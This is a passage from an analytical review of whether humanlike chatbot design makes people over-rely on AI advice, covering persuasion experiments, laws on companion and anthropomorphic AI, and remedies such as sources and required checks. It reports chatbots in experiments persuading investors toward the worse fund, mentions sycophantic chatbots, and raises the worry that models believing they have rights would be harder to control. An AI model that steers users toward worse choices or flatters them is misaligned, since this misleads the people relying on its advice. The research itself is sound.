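Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by randomly deciding which option the adviser would promote. Participants first chose how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 units per investment and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. If *x* is the amount invested each period, the better fund is the one with the larger value of:

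(*x* − charge per investment) × (1 − final charge)

For someone investing 50 units, this gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 for the first fund and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 for the second. For someone investing 100 units, the second is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. The index affects both funds equally, so the better choice for a given amount doesn't depend on the market or on how cautious the investor is.

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The other groups could chat with a neutrally presented chatbot, a chatbot that supposedly came from their bank, or a person. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. The results were:

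| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The last column measures how much advisers swayed people, whether toward the better fund or the worse one. Chatbots swayed people much more than ordinary participants did, so they helped more when they promoted the better fund and did more harm when they promoted the worse one. People whose investment made the second fund the better choice chose it 87.7% of the time without advice. That fell to about 48% when a chatbot argued for the other fund, and to 70.5% when an ordinary participant did.

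The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser. Professionals had about 10 points less influence than the two chatbots combined, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points, and about 12 points more than ordinary participants, with a similar margin. If the second difference is real, expertise increased influence among advisers who were all human.

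Investors followed the bank's chatbot just as closely as the neutral one, even though they knew that someone else would earn a bonus depending on their choice. They didn't know which choice would trigger the bonus. If people follow AI advisers because they feel that the adviser is on their side, this disclosure should have reduced the chatbot's influence.

### Effort, fluency and knowledge

One objection to these comparisons is that the people and chatbots differed in much more than humanness. In the donation study, the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 64.5. The AI was also more likely to share facts about the charity, give reasons and suggest an amount. In the investment study, the number of messages was similar, but the chatbot's were longer and more analytical. The chatbot was also better at identifying the better fund. When the researchers asked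 the model which fund was better without telling it what to promote, it was right 99% of the time.

The objection is correct, and it means that these studies can't show that being human makes an adviser less influential. A person who read out the chatbot's words might have had at least as much influence. But effort, fluency and knowledge also make an adviser seem competent, so if chatbots have more influence because of them, that is what the competence explanation predicts. The studies leave open whether being human is an advantage, but they show that any such advantage is too small to make up for these differences.

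Human advisers in a text chat also lack much of what makes them seem human, such as a face and a voice. In the donation study, only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a person. The results didn't change much when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed it. A friend giving advice in person might still have more influence than either a human or an AI in a text chat.

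Greubel and colleagues tried to measure how much of the chatbot's advantage came from better arguments. They had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each transcript from 1 to 9, and the AI's transcripts averaged 6.22 against 4.73 for the humans'. People chose the promoted fund 12.2 percentage points more often with AI advisers. Adjusting for the persuasiveness score cut this gap to 2.2 points, but when the researchers also adjusted for features of the language, such as its emotional tone, the gap was 6.3 points. The score therefore seems to account for about four-fifths of the gap or about half of it, depending on whether the analysis includes those language features.

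This analysis adjusts for argument quality, which the researchers didn't assign. Investors who asked better questions may have drawn out better arguments and also been easier to convince. GPT-5 mini was both the adviser and the judge, so it may have rated its own style of argument too highly, although ratings by another company's model gave similar results. Greubel and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say that it doesn't identify the cause.

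### The same advice under a different label

A cleaner approach is to keep the advice the same and change only who it supposedly comes from. *Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026) did this with 354 adults in South Korea. Participants made eight numerical judgments, such as how many blue shapes were in a picture or how cautious a person looked. They then saw four opinions and judged again. The opinions were the same for everyone, but some people saw them beside ordinary Korean names and others beside the names and logos of well-known AI services.

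The study measured conformity as:

(distance before − distance after) ÷ (distance before + distance after)

The distance is between the participant's judgment and the average of the four opinions, and someone who halves it scores 0.33. People conformed more to the AI services, by about 0.05 on this scale (p = 0.010). Effort, fluency and knowledge could not differ, so the main objection to the donation and investment studies does not apply here. The result also goes against the humanness explanation, though the effect is small.

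People who reported more social exclusion conformed less to the AI opinions, while exclusion had no detectable link with conformity to human opinions. If people followed AI because it felt like company, one might expect those who felt more excluded to conform to it more. But participants weren't randomly assigned to feel excluded, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Colombatto and Fleming also changed only the label, in an experiment with 52 people who could revise their judgments of noisy images after receiving advice. They report that people changed their answers more often when the advice came from a "computer algorithm" than from an equally accurate participant. But the published figures are inconsistent. Participants changed 29.5% of the answers that the advice contradicted, while the averages from the statistical model, converted into percentages, are about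 87% for the algorithm and 61% for the person. Those averages would make more sense if the model was predicting answers that people *kept*, in which case participants may have followed the algorithm less. However, participants rated the algorithm as more competent and more trustworthy, and higher ratings went with more advice-taking, which supports the published conclusion. The raw rates for each adviser would show which one participants followed more.

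Labeling an opinion as AI-generated makes its source seem less human, but it may also make people expect the source to be better at counting shapes. The next question is whether the label has a different effect on tasks that people think machines are bad at.

### Social and analytical tasks

Hertz and Wiese (2019) found that people choosing between human and machine advisers picked humans more often for social tasks and machines more often for analytical ones. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, takes such results as support for the idea that people look for an adviser that suits the task. Holbrook and colleagues also raised this idea about robots.

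The evidence on whether people follow advice is weaker than the evidence on which adviser they choose. Lee and colleagues expected the advantage of AI to be larger on objective judgments than on subjective ones, as earlier research had suggested. The advantage was about 0.06 on objective judgments and 0.03 on subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for subjective judgments includes a small advantage for humans.

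Colombatto and Fleming found a clearer difference in what people think of the adviser. When participants watched a person and an algorithm with identical accuracy judge images or answer questions about countries' populations, they thought the algorithm was more confident, competent and trustworthy. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, none of these ratings differed significantly overall. Participants in that experiment didn't receive advice, so it can't show whether they would have stopped favouring the algorithm when deciding what to do. Still, the competence explanation would predict the change in perceived competence if people think of reading faces as a human skill.

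## What current and proposed rules on humanlike AI restrict

Governments and companies have been writing rules about humanlike AI design, mostly for reasons other than its effect on how people use advice. They worry that people will mistake a machine for a person or become attached to it, and that chatbots will harm children. They rarely mention adults who follow a wrong answer.

Many of the rules also restrict less than their names suggest. A law on "companion" or "anthropomorphic" AI may let a company keep the face, the name and the warm voice, and require only a notice or a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. The main rules are:

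| Rule | What it applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact with people, and some AI-generated content | Applies since August 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI | Humanlike interaction services | In force since July 2026 |
| Washington State's HB 2225 | Companion chatbots | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
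| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Chatbots available to the public | Bill; passed committee in April 2026 |
| Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct | Microsoft's own models | Draft; due to guide development from 2027 |

Other US states have laws like California's. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, list 16 enacted laws in 15 states that deal specifically with chatbots and count 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

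### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design interactive AI systems so that users learn of the systems' "artificial, non-human nature", as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) puts it. The duty doesn't apply where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A text box labelled "AI Assistant" may therefore need no further notice, but a talking face that could pass for a person on a video call probably does. The rule is meant to address the risk of impersonation and deception, according to the Act's preamble.

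The EU has recently delayed several parts of the Act, but Mondaq (2026) explains that within Article 50, the delay covered only the requirement to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, so the whole article now applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article but aren't legally binding.

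California's disclosure duty is narrower. Section 22602(a), as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. Companies must separately tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is AI. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), identifies the harm as emotional manipulation, particularly in how companion chatbots respond to talk of suicide and self-harm.

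Of the 16 state laws that Gluck and Fryc list, 14 require some kind of notice to all users that the chatbot isn't human. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require the notice to be repeated every three hours, or every hour for minors.

These notices are meant to keep people from mistaking an AI for a human. A notice can be accurate even when the AI gives a wrong answer about ibuprofen and warfarin. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, nearly everyone who took GPT-5's advice had already recognised it as an AI.

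### Limiting humanlike features

State laws mention humanlike features most often in their definitions. California's law covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features", according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Washington's law covers systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship with a user", according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

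New York's definition is more specific. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* lists three things by which a chatbot can simulate a relationship:

- using what it remembers from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation
- asking questions about emotions that the user didn't prompt
- keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life

Under definitions like these, a company can keep a chatbot's memory and unprompted questions as long as it gives the notices and takes the precautions that the law requires. The definitions may still discourage humanlike design indirectly, because a company could escape those duties by dropping either feature.

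The definitions also don't match the situations in which people take advice. California's law excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service. If a pharmacy's customer-service chatbot wrongly told someone that ibuprofen was safe to take with warfarin, the law wouldn't apply, however human the chatbot seemed. The law could still cover a companion chatbot that talked only about the user's day and never gave advice.

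Some laws limit what chatbots may do. Gluck and Fryc have a category for restrictions on chatbots "designed to mimic human behavior". Their examples of restricted behavior are fostering emotional attachment, creating secrets between the user and the chatbot, and simulating loneliness or distress. These all concern how a chatbot behaves in a relationship, rather than the faces, voices and names that most of the experiments varied.

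Legislators have paid more attention to physical bodies, but only in toys. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* describes California's SB 867 as a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys. By late August 2026, the bill had passed one chamber, and New York's legislature had passed its own toy bill.

### Limiting emotional dependence

China has the most prominent national rules aimed at humanlike AI. Five government agencies issued the final version in April 2026, following a draft in December 2025. One of a company's main duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, is to assess the safety of a humanlike interaction service and report to the provincial internet regulator before launching it. The company must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly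 active users.

Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence, cybersecurity and information security among the risks that form the background to the measures. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds manipulation and psychological harm, especially to minors and older adults. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the first aim is to promote the services' "healthy development and regulated use", so the Chinese government isn't trying to get rid of them.

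A safety assessment requires a company to examine its service but doesn't directly limit how long people use it or how attached they become. American states have tried more direct rules. Oregon's SB 1546 requires reminders every three hours for minors to take a break, according to Gluck and Fryc. They also track rules against discouraging breaks or rewarding users for staying longer.

Even if such rules reduce emotional dependence on chatbots, they might not reduce overreliance on chatbots' advice, which is a different problem. A reminder after three hours also comes too late for someone who asks one question and acts on the answer, for example by taking a pill.

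### Protecting minors

The GUARD Act is the strictest of the U.S. federal proposals. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbots to verify users' ages. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, lists emotional companions themselves as a harm, along with abusive sexual content and inducement to self-harm.

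The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously, and Covington (2026) reported afterwards that it was waiting for action by the full Senate. Civil liberties groups say the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The House has passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, which would require a reminder every three hours that a chatbot isn't human, according to Gluck and Fryc.

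State proposals vary in how much they would forbid. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1857* (2026) would prohibit companies from letting minors use chatbots "for conversational purposes" at all, but Gluck and Fryc don't list it among the bills that have passed a chamber. More commonly, states restrict particular behaviour. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) mentions limits on sexual content and requirements to stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. Arizona's governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill of this kind in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

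Protecting children, for example from chatbots that encourage self-harm, is a sufficient reason for many of these rules, whether or not humanlike design affects reliance on advice. But it doesn't by itself justify the same rules for general assistants used by adults, who were the participants in nearly all of the experiments on advice.

### Banning false claims of being human or qualified

A rule that requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is a machine also largely bars the chatbot from claiming to be a person. Claims to be a doctor or a lawyer need a separate rule, because a chatbot can admit to being an AI and still present itself as professionally qualified.

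AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025) summarises the bill as prohibiting chatbots from claiming professional status. The Record reports that the bill would also require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they lack professional credentials.

Gluck and Fryc distinguish two kinds of state rules on professional services. Some laws require a disclaimer when a chatbot gives advice that would count as legal, financial or medical. Others prohibit the kind of advice that a licensed professional would ordinarily give. Seven of the 16 enacted laws have provisions marked as covering therapy or other health services, and Colorado's also covers legal or financial services.

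These rules would have different effects if a chatbot wrongly told a user that a drug was safe. A ban on false credentials would stop it from writing "As a pharmacist, I can confirm that this is safe", but it could still give the same answer without the first three words. A disclaimer rule would add a warning to right and wrong answers alike, without changing the answers. A ban on professional advice would block the wrong answer, but if the chatbot answered 95% of drug questions correctly, it would also block 19 right answers for every wrong one. That could still be worthwhile if the wrong answers were dangerous enough and users rang a pharmacist instead, but not if they guessed.

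### What companies tell their own models to do

Companies also decide how their models may present themselves. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which the company opened for public consultation in September, covers the models Microsoft builds itself. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026), the code opposes rights and legal personhood for AI models and says developers shouldn't design them to deceive users. It also prohibits anthropomorphizing AI, which appears to go further than OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules.

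Two days later, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, explained his thinking in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He argues that AI systems have no feelings and that developers must not train them to act as though they do. He mainly criticizes the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. It encourages Claude to "embrace certain human-like qualities" and describes questions about its moral status and consciousness as "deeply uncertain". Suleyman expects a model trained this way to act like a colleague or friend, and to present itself as having desires and a self.

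He warns that people would come to grant rights to AI systems, and that a system that believed it had rights would be much harder to control. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because Claude's doubts about its own status come from its training and so can't be evidence that it has feelings. That is a fair point, but if developers train a model to deny having feelings, its denials aren't evidence that it lacks them.

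Neither side of this dispute is mainly concerned with advice. An assistant could deny having feelings whenever asked and still wrongly tell a user, in an expert tone, that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

### Overreliance and misleading signs of competence

The EU's AI Act mentions overreliance in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems such as some medical devices, but not in its rules on chatbots that seem human. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. This applies regardless of how human the system seems, but it would usually not cover a general chatbot that someone asks about a drug. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, with those for robot-assisted surgical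 devices delayed until August 2028.

The laws on humanlike AI contain only hints of the same concern. The law firm Perkins Coie describes California's SB 243 as a response to worries about how chatbots influence users' behaviour, emotional well-being and "decision-making over time". Decision-making could include following bad advice. But that description is the firm's interpretation, and the legislature's own summary is about emotional manipulation and self-harm.

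Rules against false professional claims come closest to addressing misleading signs of competence, since a credential is a reason to think someone knows the answer. Washington's HB 2225, the only enacted law that Gluck and Fryc mark as covering sycophancy, may also help, because a chatbot that always agrees with its users can seem more expert than it is. Legislators may have been thinking more of flattery that keeps people talking than of false answers, but limiting sycophancy could reduce both.

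The laws on humanlike AI don't appear to restrict most other signs of competence, including confident wording, long explanations and references to research that the user can't open. Companies go further in their own rules. Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution not to express more confidence than it has, and OpenAI asks its models in its published Model Spec to express uncertainty where it matters. The companies can change these rules at any time, and a model may not follow them. It would be harder to write the same requirement into law, because an inspector can see at a glance whether a chatbot displays a notice, but has to test it on many questions to find out whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

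## Would restricting humanlike design reduce overreliance?

Legislators have mostly restricted humanlike AI for reasons other than bad advice, but many researchers argue that humanlike design also makes people rely on AI too much. If they are right, removing the face, the name or the friendly manner should mean that fewer people take ibuprofen with warfarin when a chatbot wrongly approves it. The argument has four premises, and it needs all of them:

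1. Humanlike design makes users see an AI system as more human.
2. Seeing a system as more human makes users more likely to follow its advice.
3. The added reliance is often unwarranted.
4. Removing the humanlike features would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

Researchers who make this case rarely ask for a ban. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages*, object to "gratuitous" humanlike features and advise developers to consider which ones suit each use. They worry less about people shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner than about companies marketing a chatbot as empathetic or all-knowing. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, want developers to weigh each feature's benefits against how likely and severe its harms are.

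### Does humanlike design make AI seem more human?

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models*, had 1,101 people talk to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They randomly assigned each person to a version told to behave in humanlike ways either often or rarely. These behaviours included showing empathy, claiming to have feelings or a body, and saying "I".

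On the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale, the more humanlike version averaged 4 out of 5 and the less humanlike version 3.25. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the more humanlike version would have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The less humanlike version also showed far fewer of these behaviours than the ordinary model, so developers seem able to make a chatbot seem less human by changing what it writes.

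The effect may vary by country. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the most humanlike chatbot seemed significantly more human than the plainest one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. But the samples in each country were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in the other three.

People also see human qualities in fairly plain text. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) had 350 Americans judge 700 AI answers, with two people judging each one. About 80% of the answers seemed humanlike in some way to at least one of their two judges. Abercrombie and colleagues accept that people may personify a system whatever its developers do. But the argument for restriction only requires that design makes a difference, and the Gemini experiment is good evidence that it does.

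A rule would have to cover whole conversations, however, because testing only single answers would miss much of what makes a chatbot seem human. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran simulated five-turn conversations with four language models and looked for 14 humanlike behaviours. For nine of them, the behaviour first appeared after the opening reply in at least half of the conversations that contained it.

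### Does seeming human make people follow advice?

Abercrombie and colleagues argue that people trust a system more when it behaves more like a human, even if it doesn't deserve that trust. They cite research by Chiesurin and colleagues in which very natural-sounding answers led people to place unjustified trust in the answers' factual claims.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who trusted an AI more at the start of a question switched to its advice more often (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 in different tasks) and followed more wrong advice (0.50 to 0.78). These correlations are much higher than the 0.425 in the fact-checking study, partly because they use average behaviour at each level of trust, which hides differences between individuals.

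The experiments that changed a system's design give little evidence that humanlike design raises trust, which is the first step in the argument that it raises reliance by raising trust. A human shape didn't make people follow a robot more in the drone experiments, and a photograph and a name had no detectable effect on trust in a financial adviser. In the trust game, people sent almost the same amount of money to the most and least humanlike chatbots. The best evidence that humanlike design raises reliance is probably the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which a warm manner roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with wrong answers, though with a wide margin of error.

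People who trust a chatbot may still check what it tells them. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that much of the research on trust and reliance comes from decision-support systems, where users often can't check a recommendation before they have to act. Chatbot users can look up a fact, ask for another answer or ask for an explanation, but they may not do so. Nearly a third of the participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues never opened an ordinary website.

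Those who favour restrictions can reply that the effects may be too small for these experiments to detect but still matter across a billion users. Akbulut and colleagues expect the harms to become more likely as AI becomes more capable and more common in daily life. Most of the experiments could have missed an increase of a few percentage points, but this reply only explains why a small effect would be important and gives no reason to think there is one.

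Vulnerable people may also respond differently from typical participants. Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence that loneliness makes people see robots as more human and seek attachments to virtual companions. Abercrombie and colleagues count the very young, the elderly, people with illnesses or disabilities, and those who know little about the subject among the vulnerable.

So far, the results on social isolation don't fit this worry well. In the South Korean conformity experiment, people who felt more excluded conformed less to AI opinions, and in the population quiz, frequent users of companion apps followed ChatGPT less. But both are correlations from low-stakes tasks with adults, so we can infer little from them about a lonely teenager who asks a companion app about medication. If vulnerable users rely more on humanlike systems, that would support protections for them more than a rule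 for everyone.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of long-term studies. People may be unmoved by a friendly chatbot after ten minutes but defer to it after six months. Akbulut and colleagues call for long studies for this reason, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that their brief chats can't show how relationships develop. In their paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that emotional attachment could increase reliance on practical advice as well as emotional support, but they leave this question to future research.

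The four-week ChatGPT trial measured emotional dependence, not whether people took advice, so it doesn't show whether restricting humanlike design would reduce overreliance. Longer use could also reduce reliance by giving people more chances to catch the system's mistakes. A good test would randomly assign people a plain or a humanlike assistant for several months, then add a few harmless errors to its answers and count how many people acted on them.

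### When is the added reliance unwarranted?

A chatbot's name and friendly greeting are the same whether its answer is right or wrong, so they give the user no reason to believe the answer. Akbulut and colleagues see nothing wrong with encouraging trust that matches a system's true ability, but they object to developers encouraging it through feelings of closeness. In this sense, any reliance that comes from humanlike design alone is unwarranted, even when the advice is right.

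Unwarranted reliance can still be useful. If a friendly manner persuades someone to accept a correct warning about warfarin, they are better off. People also ignore good advice, and Yazan and colleagues note that this can do as much harm as following bad advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, people with less trust rejected correct advice more often, with correlations of −0.74 to −0.90.

Suppose that a billion people each ask a chatbot one health question a year, that 1% of the answers are wrong, and that removing its friendly manner makes people two percentage points less likely to follow any answer. These numbers are invented, but they give:

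wrong answers no longer followed = 1 billion × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200,000

right answers no longer followed = 1 billion × 0.99 × 0.02 = 19.8 million

The plainer chatbot would do more good than harm only if following a wrong answer were, on average, more than 99 times as bad as ignoring a right one. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, this break-even ratio is:

(1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

With 10% of answers wrong, the ratio falls to 9. Internal bleeding may well be 99 times as bad as an untreated headache, but following a bad film recommendation isn't 99 times as bad as missing a good one. So the case for restricting humanlike design is strongest where errors are common and dangerous, and it weakens as systems become more accurate. The calculation assumes that a plainer manner reduces reliance on right and wrong answers equally, which Yazan and colleagues' estimates for warmth roughly support.

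Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance becomes a more pressing problem as systems improve, because the remaining errors are more convincing and harder to detect. They may be right, but that is mainly a reason to help users find errors, and removing a chatbot's name doesn't do that.

The same researchers had three language models sort 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They counted a report as overreliance only if all three models agreed. The number of such reports rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. These reports are evidence that overreliance causes harm, but not that humanlike design is to blame. In one well-known case, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers were presumably misled because the citations looked genuine. That false sign of competence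 would have been just as convincing from a model without a friendly manner.

### What happens when AI sounds less human?

One way to reduce humanlike presentation is to describe AI products in plainer words. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two personal assistants or two tutoring apps. In each pair, the researchers randomly gave one product a humanlike description and the other a plain one. Humanlike descriptions used words such as "know" and "decide", or compared software with a brain.

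The humanlike wording made very little difference to which product participants chose. When they chose which product they would trust for themselves, they picked the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times. The humanlike share was 51%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49.6% to 52.4% if every choice is treated as independent. It was also 51% when they chose which product would give its users better output.

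Personal assistants, the closest of the eight products to a chatbot, were an exception. People chose the humanlike description 56% of the time, which is still statistically significant after correcting for testing eight pairs. Recommendation systems had the same result. But the wording also changed how intelligent the products sounded. One assistant was "powered by artificial intelligence" in the humanlike description and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the plain one, so people may have preferred the assistant that seemed more intelligent.

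Plain wording also confused some participants. One said they would trust the pattern-matching assistant with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising it was AI. Inie and colleagues consider this a significant risk of avoiding familiar terms. Their study measured stated trust in products that participants did not use, so it is only indirect evidence about reliance. Chen and colleagues did measure reliance, and found that people who watched a video presenting AI as a machine agreed with the AI's answers about as often as people who watched no video.

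Changing what the AI itself writes is a more direct remedy, but researchers have often proposed it without testing it. Cheng and colleagues found 11 papers that suggested ways to make AI text less humanlike, and only five had tested whether the changes worked even in that limited sense. They then asked their 350 participants to rewrite AI answers so that they sounded less human, and sorted the edits into 28 kinds. They didn't test how any of the edits affected reliance, but earlier findings on hedging, length and sources suggest that some would help users judge an answer and others would hinder them:

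| Edit | Why the original seemed human | Probable effect on judging the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "maybe" and statements of confidence | They suggest that the system can feel doubt | Harder, if the system hedges its doubtful answers |
| Remove information that nobody asked for | It suggests a thought process | Easier, because people trust longer answers too much |
| Attribute claims to sources | Unattributed claims can sound like the system's opinions | Easier, if users can open relevant sources |
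| Remove "I" and "my" | They suggest a sense of self | Probably little change |
| Correct mistakes | Making errors seems human | Fewer errors, but perhaps fewer warning signs |

The first row is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce overreliance by restricting humanlike language. Abercrombie and colleagues also recognise that a phrase such as "I'm not sure but" can stop people from overestimating an answer while making the system seem more human. A rule that restricted expressions of doubt as a humanlike feature could leave users with the same wrong answer about warfarin, stated more confidently. Ibrahim and colleagues think that humanlike behaviours carry very different risks, and that saying "I" is relatively harmless.

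Some edits don't even make the text less strange. One participant changed an AI's claim that it was "a young teenager from 2008 to 2012" to say it was "a young AI" in those years.

### Would users miss the humanlike features?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people who had just talked to a chatbot whether they would prefer it to be more or less humanlike, and 76.2% chose more. On this evidence, restrictions would take away something most users want. The researchers oppose "blanket restrictions" and favour rules that depend on the culture, the users and the purpose, though their evidence for differences between countries is exploratory.

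Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what users like. They used an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate whether a piece of text was more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

humanlike tone = log (probability after "he said" or "she said" ÷ probability after "it said")

The researchers measured how human the text sounded in more than 400,000 examples from collections of AI answers and user preferences. On their scale, a greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below it. When people had compared two answers to the same prompt, they tended to prefer the one that sounded less human. Participants in a smaller study felt that phrases such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative.

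Both findings may be right. Someone comparing two answers to a question probably wants the facts without the pleasantries, while someone chatting about food may want better conversation. In the ten-country study, people mostly judged humanness by the flow of the conversation and whether the chatbot understood them, so by "more humanlike" they may have meant "easier to talk to". If so, developers could remove pleasantries from factual answers without users losing much, but users of a companion app would lose much more if it became terse.

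Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also trained a model to sound less human without making it perform worse, so a restriction seems technically feasible without much loss of performance. However, the humanlike responses in their data tended to use language typical of low-status speakers, while plainer ones were more analytical. People tend to see high-status speakers as more competent, so a plainer chatbot might sound more like an expert. The competence explanation predicts that people would follow such a chatbot more. Nobody has shown that this happens, but tests of a restriction should measure perceived competence as well as perceived humanness.

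### How do other remedies compare?

Several other changes have measurably affected whether people follow wrong advice. The table compares them with two changes that make AI seem less friendly or less like a companion. The warmth figures are converted from published odds ratios, assuming a person has a 50% chance of agreeing with a neutral chatbot.

| Change | Following wrong advice | Following right advice |
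|---|---|---|
| Feedback showing that the adviser is always wrong (Jones and colleagues) | Falls from 48% to 21% | Not tested on the final question |
| Feedback showing that the adviser is always right (Jones and colleagues) | Rises from 38% to 67% | Not tested on the final question |
| Clickable sources (Kim and colleagues) | Falls by 8 points | Rises by 4 points |
| Neutral manner instead of a warm one (Yazan and colleagues) | Falls by 17 points (2 to 30) | Falls by 16 points (from a 29-point fall to a 1-point rise) |
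| Presenting AI as a machine instead of a companion (Chen and colleagues) | Falls by about 2 points for all advice, within the margin of error | Included in the figure on the left |

The tasks differed too much to rank the effects fairly by size, and the figure for warmth is probably too high because it comes from a small study. The direction of the effects is more informative. Sources helped people reject wrong answers and accept right ones, while a neutral manner seems to have made people more sceptical of both. With feedback, people learned which adviser was reliable, but they also became more vulnerable to a good adviser's rare mistakes.

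Wording that expresses uncertainty can change reliance far more than anything in the table. But it has the same drawback as a neutral manner unless the system hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

Required checks make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. An interface might ask users to commit to their own answer first, or delay the AI's answer for a few seconds. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance. Biswas and Lin are more cautious, saying that these checks may reduce overreliance but require more effort. Since many people use AI to save effort, a check on every answer would be unpopular, and users might soon click through it without thinking. It makes more sense to reserve checks for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those involving drug interactions or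 large payments.

A developer could combine these remedies with changes to humanlike design, for example by adding sources and dropping emojis. But there is better evidence for reducing overreliance by helping users judge answers than by making the system seem less human.

### Do the findings apply to agents that act?

AI agents carry out tasks such as buying things, editing files or sending messages. People rely on agents when they delegate tasks and when they approve the actions an agent proposes. Ibrahim and colleagues count inappropriate delegation as overreliance, along with accepting wrong outputs. For example, a user who takes warfarin overrelies on an agent by approving its offer to order ibuprofen, even though the user never asked for advice.

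The switch rate doesn't suit this situation, because the user often has no first answer to change. Two better measures are how often people delegate tasks that the agent does badly and what share of its wrong actions they approve. Humanlike design could affect only one of them. For example, a friendly manner might make an agent seem like a good choice for planning a party, but make no difference by the time the user is asked to approve a fortieth action.

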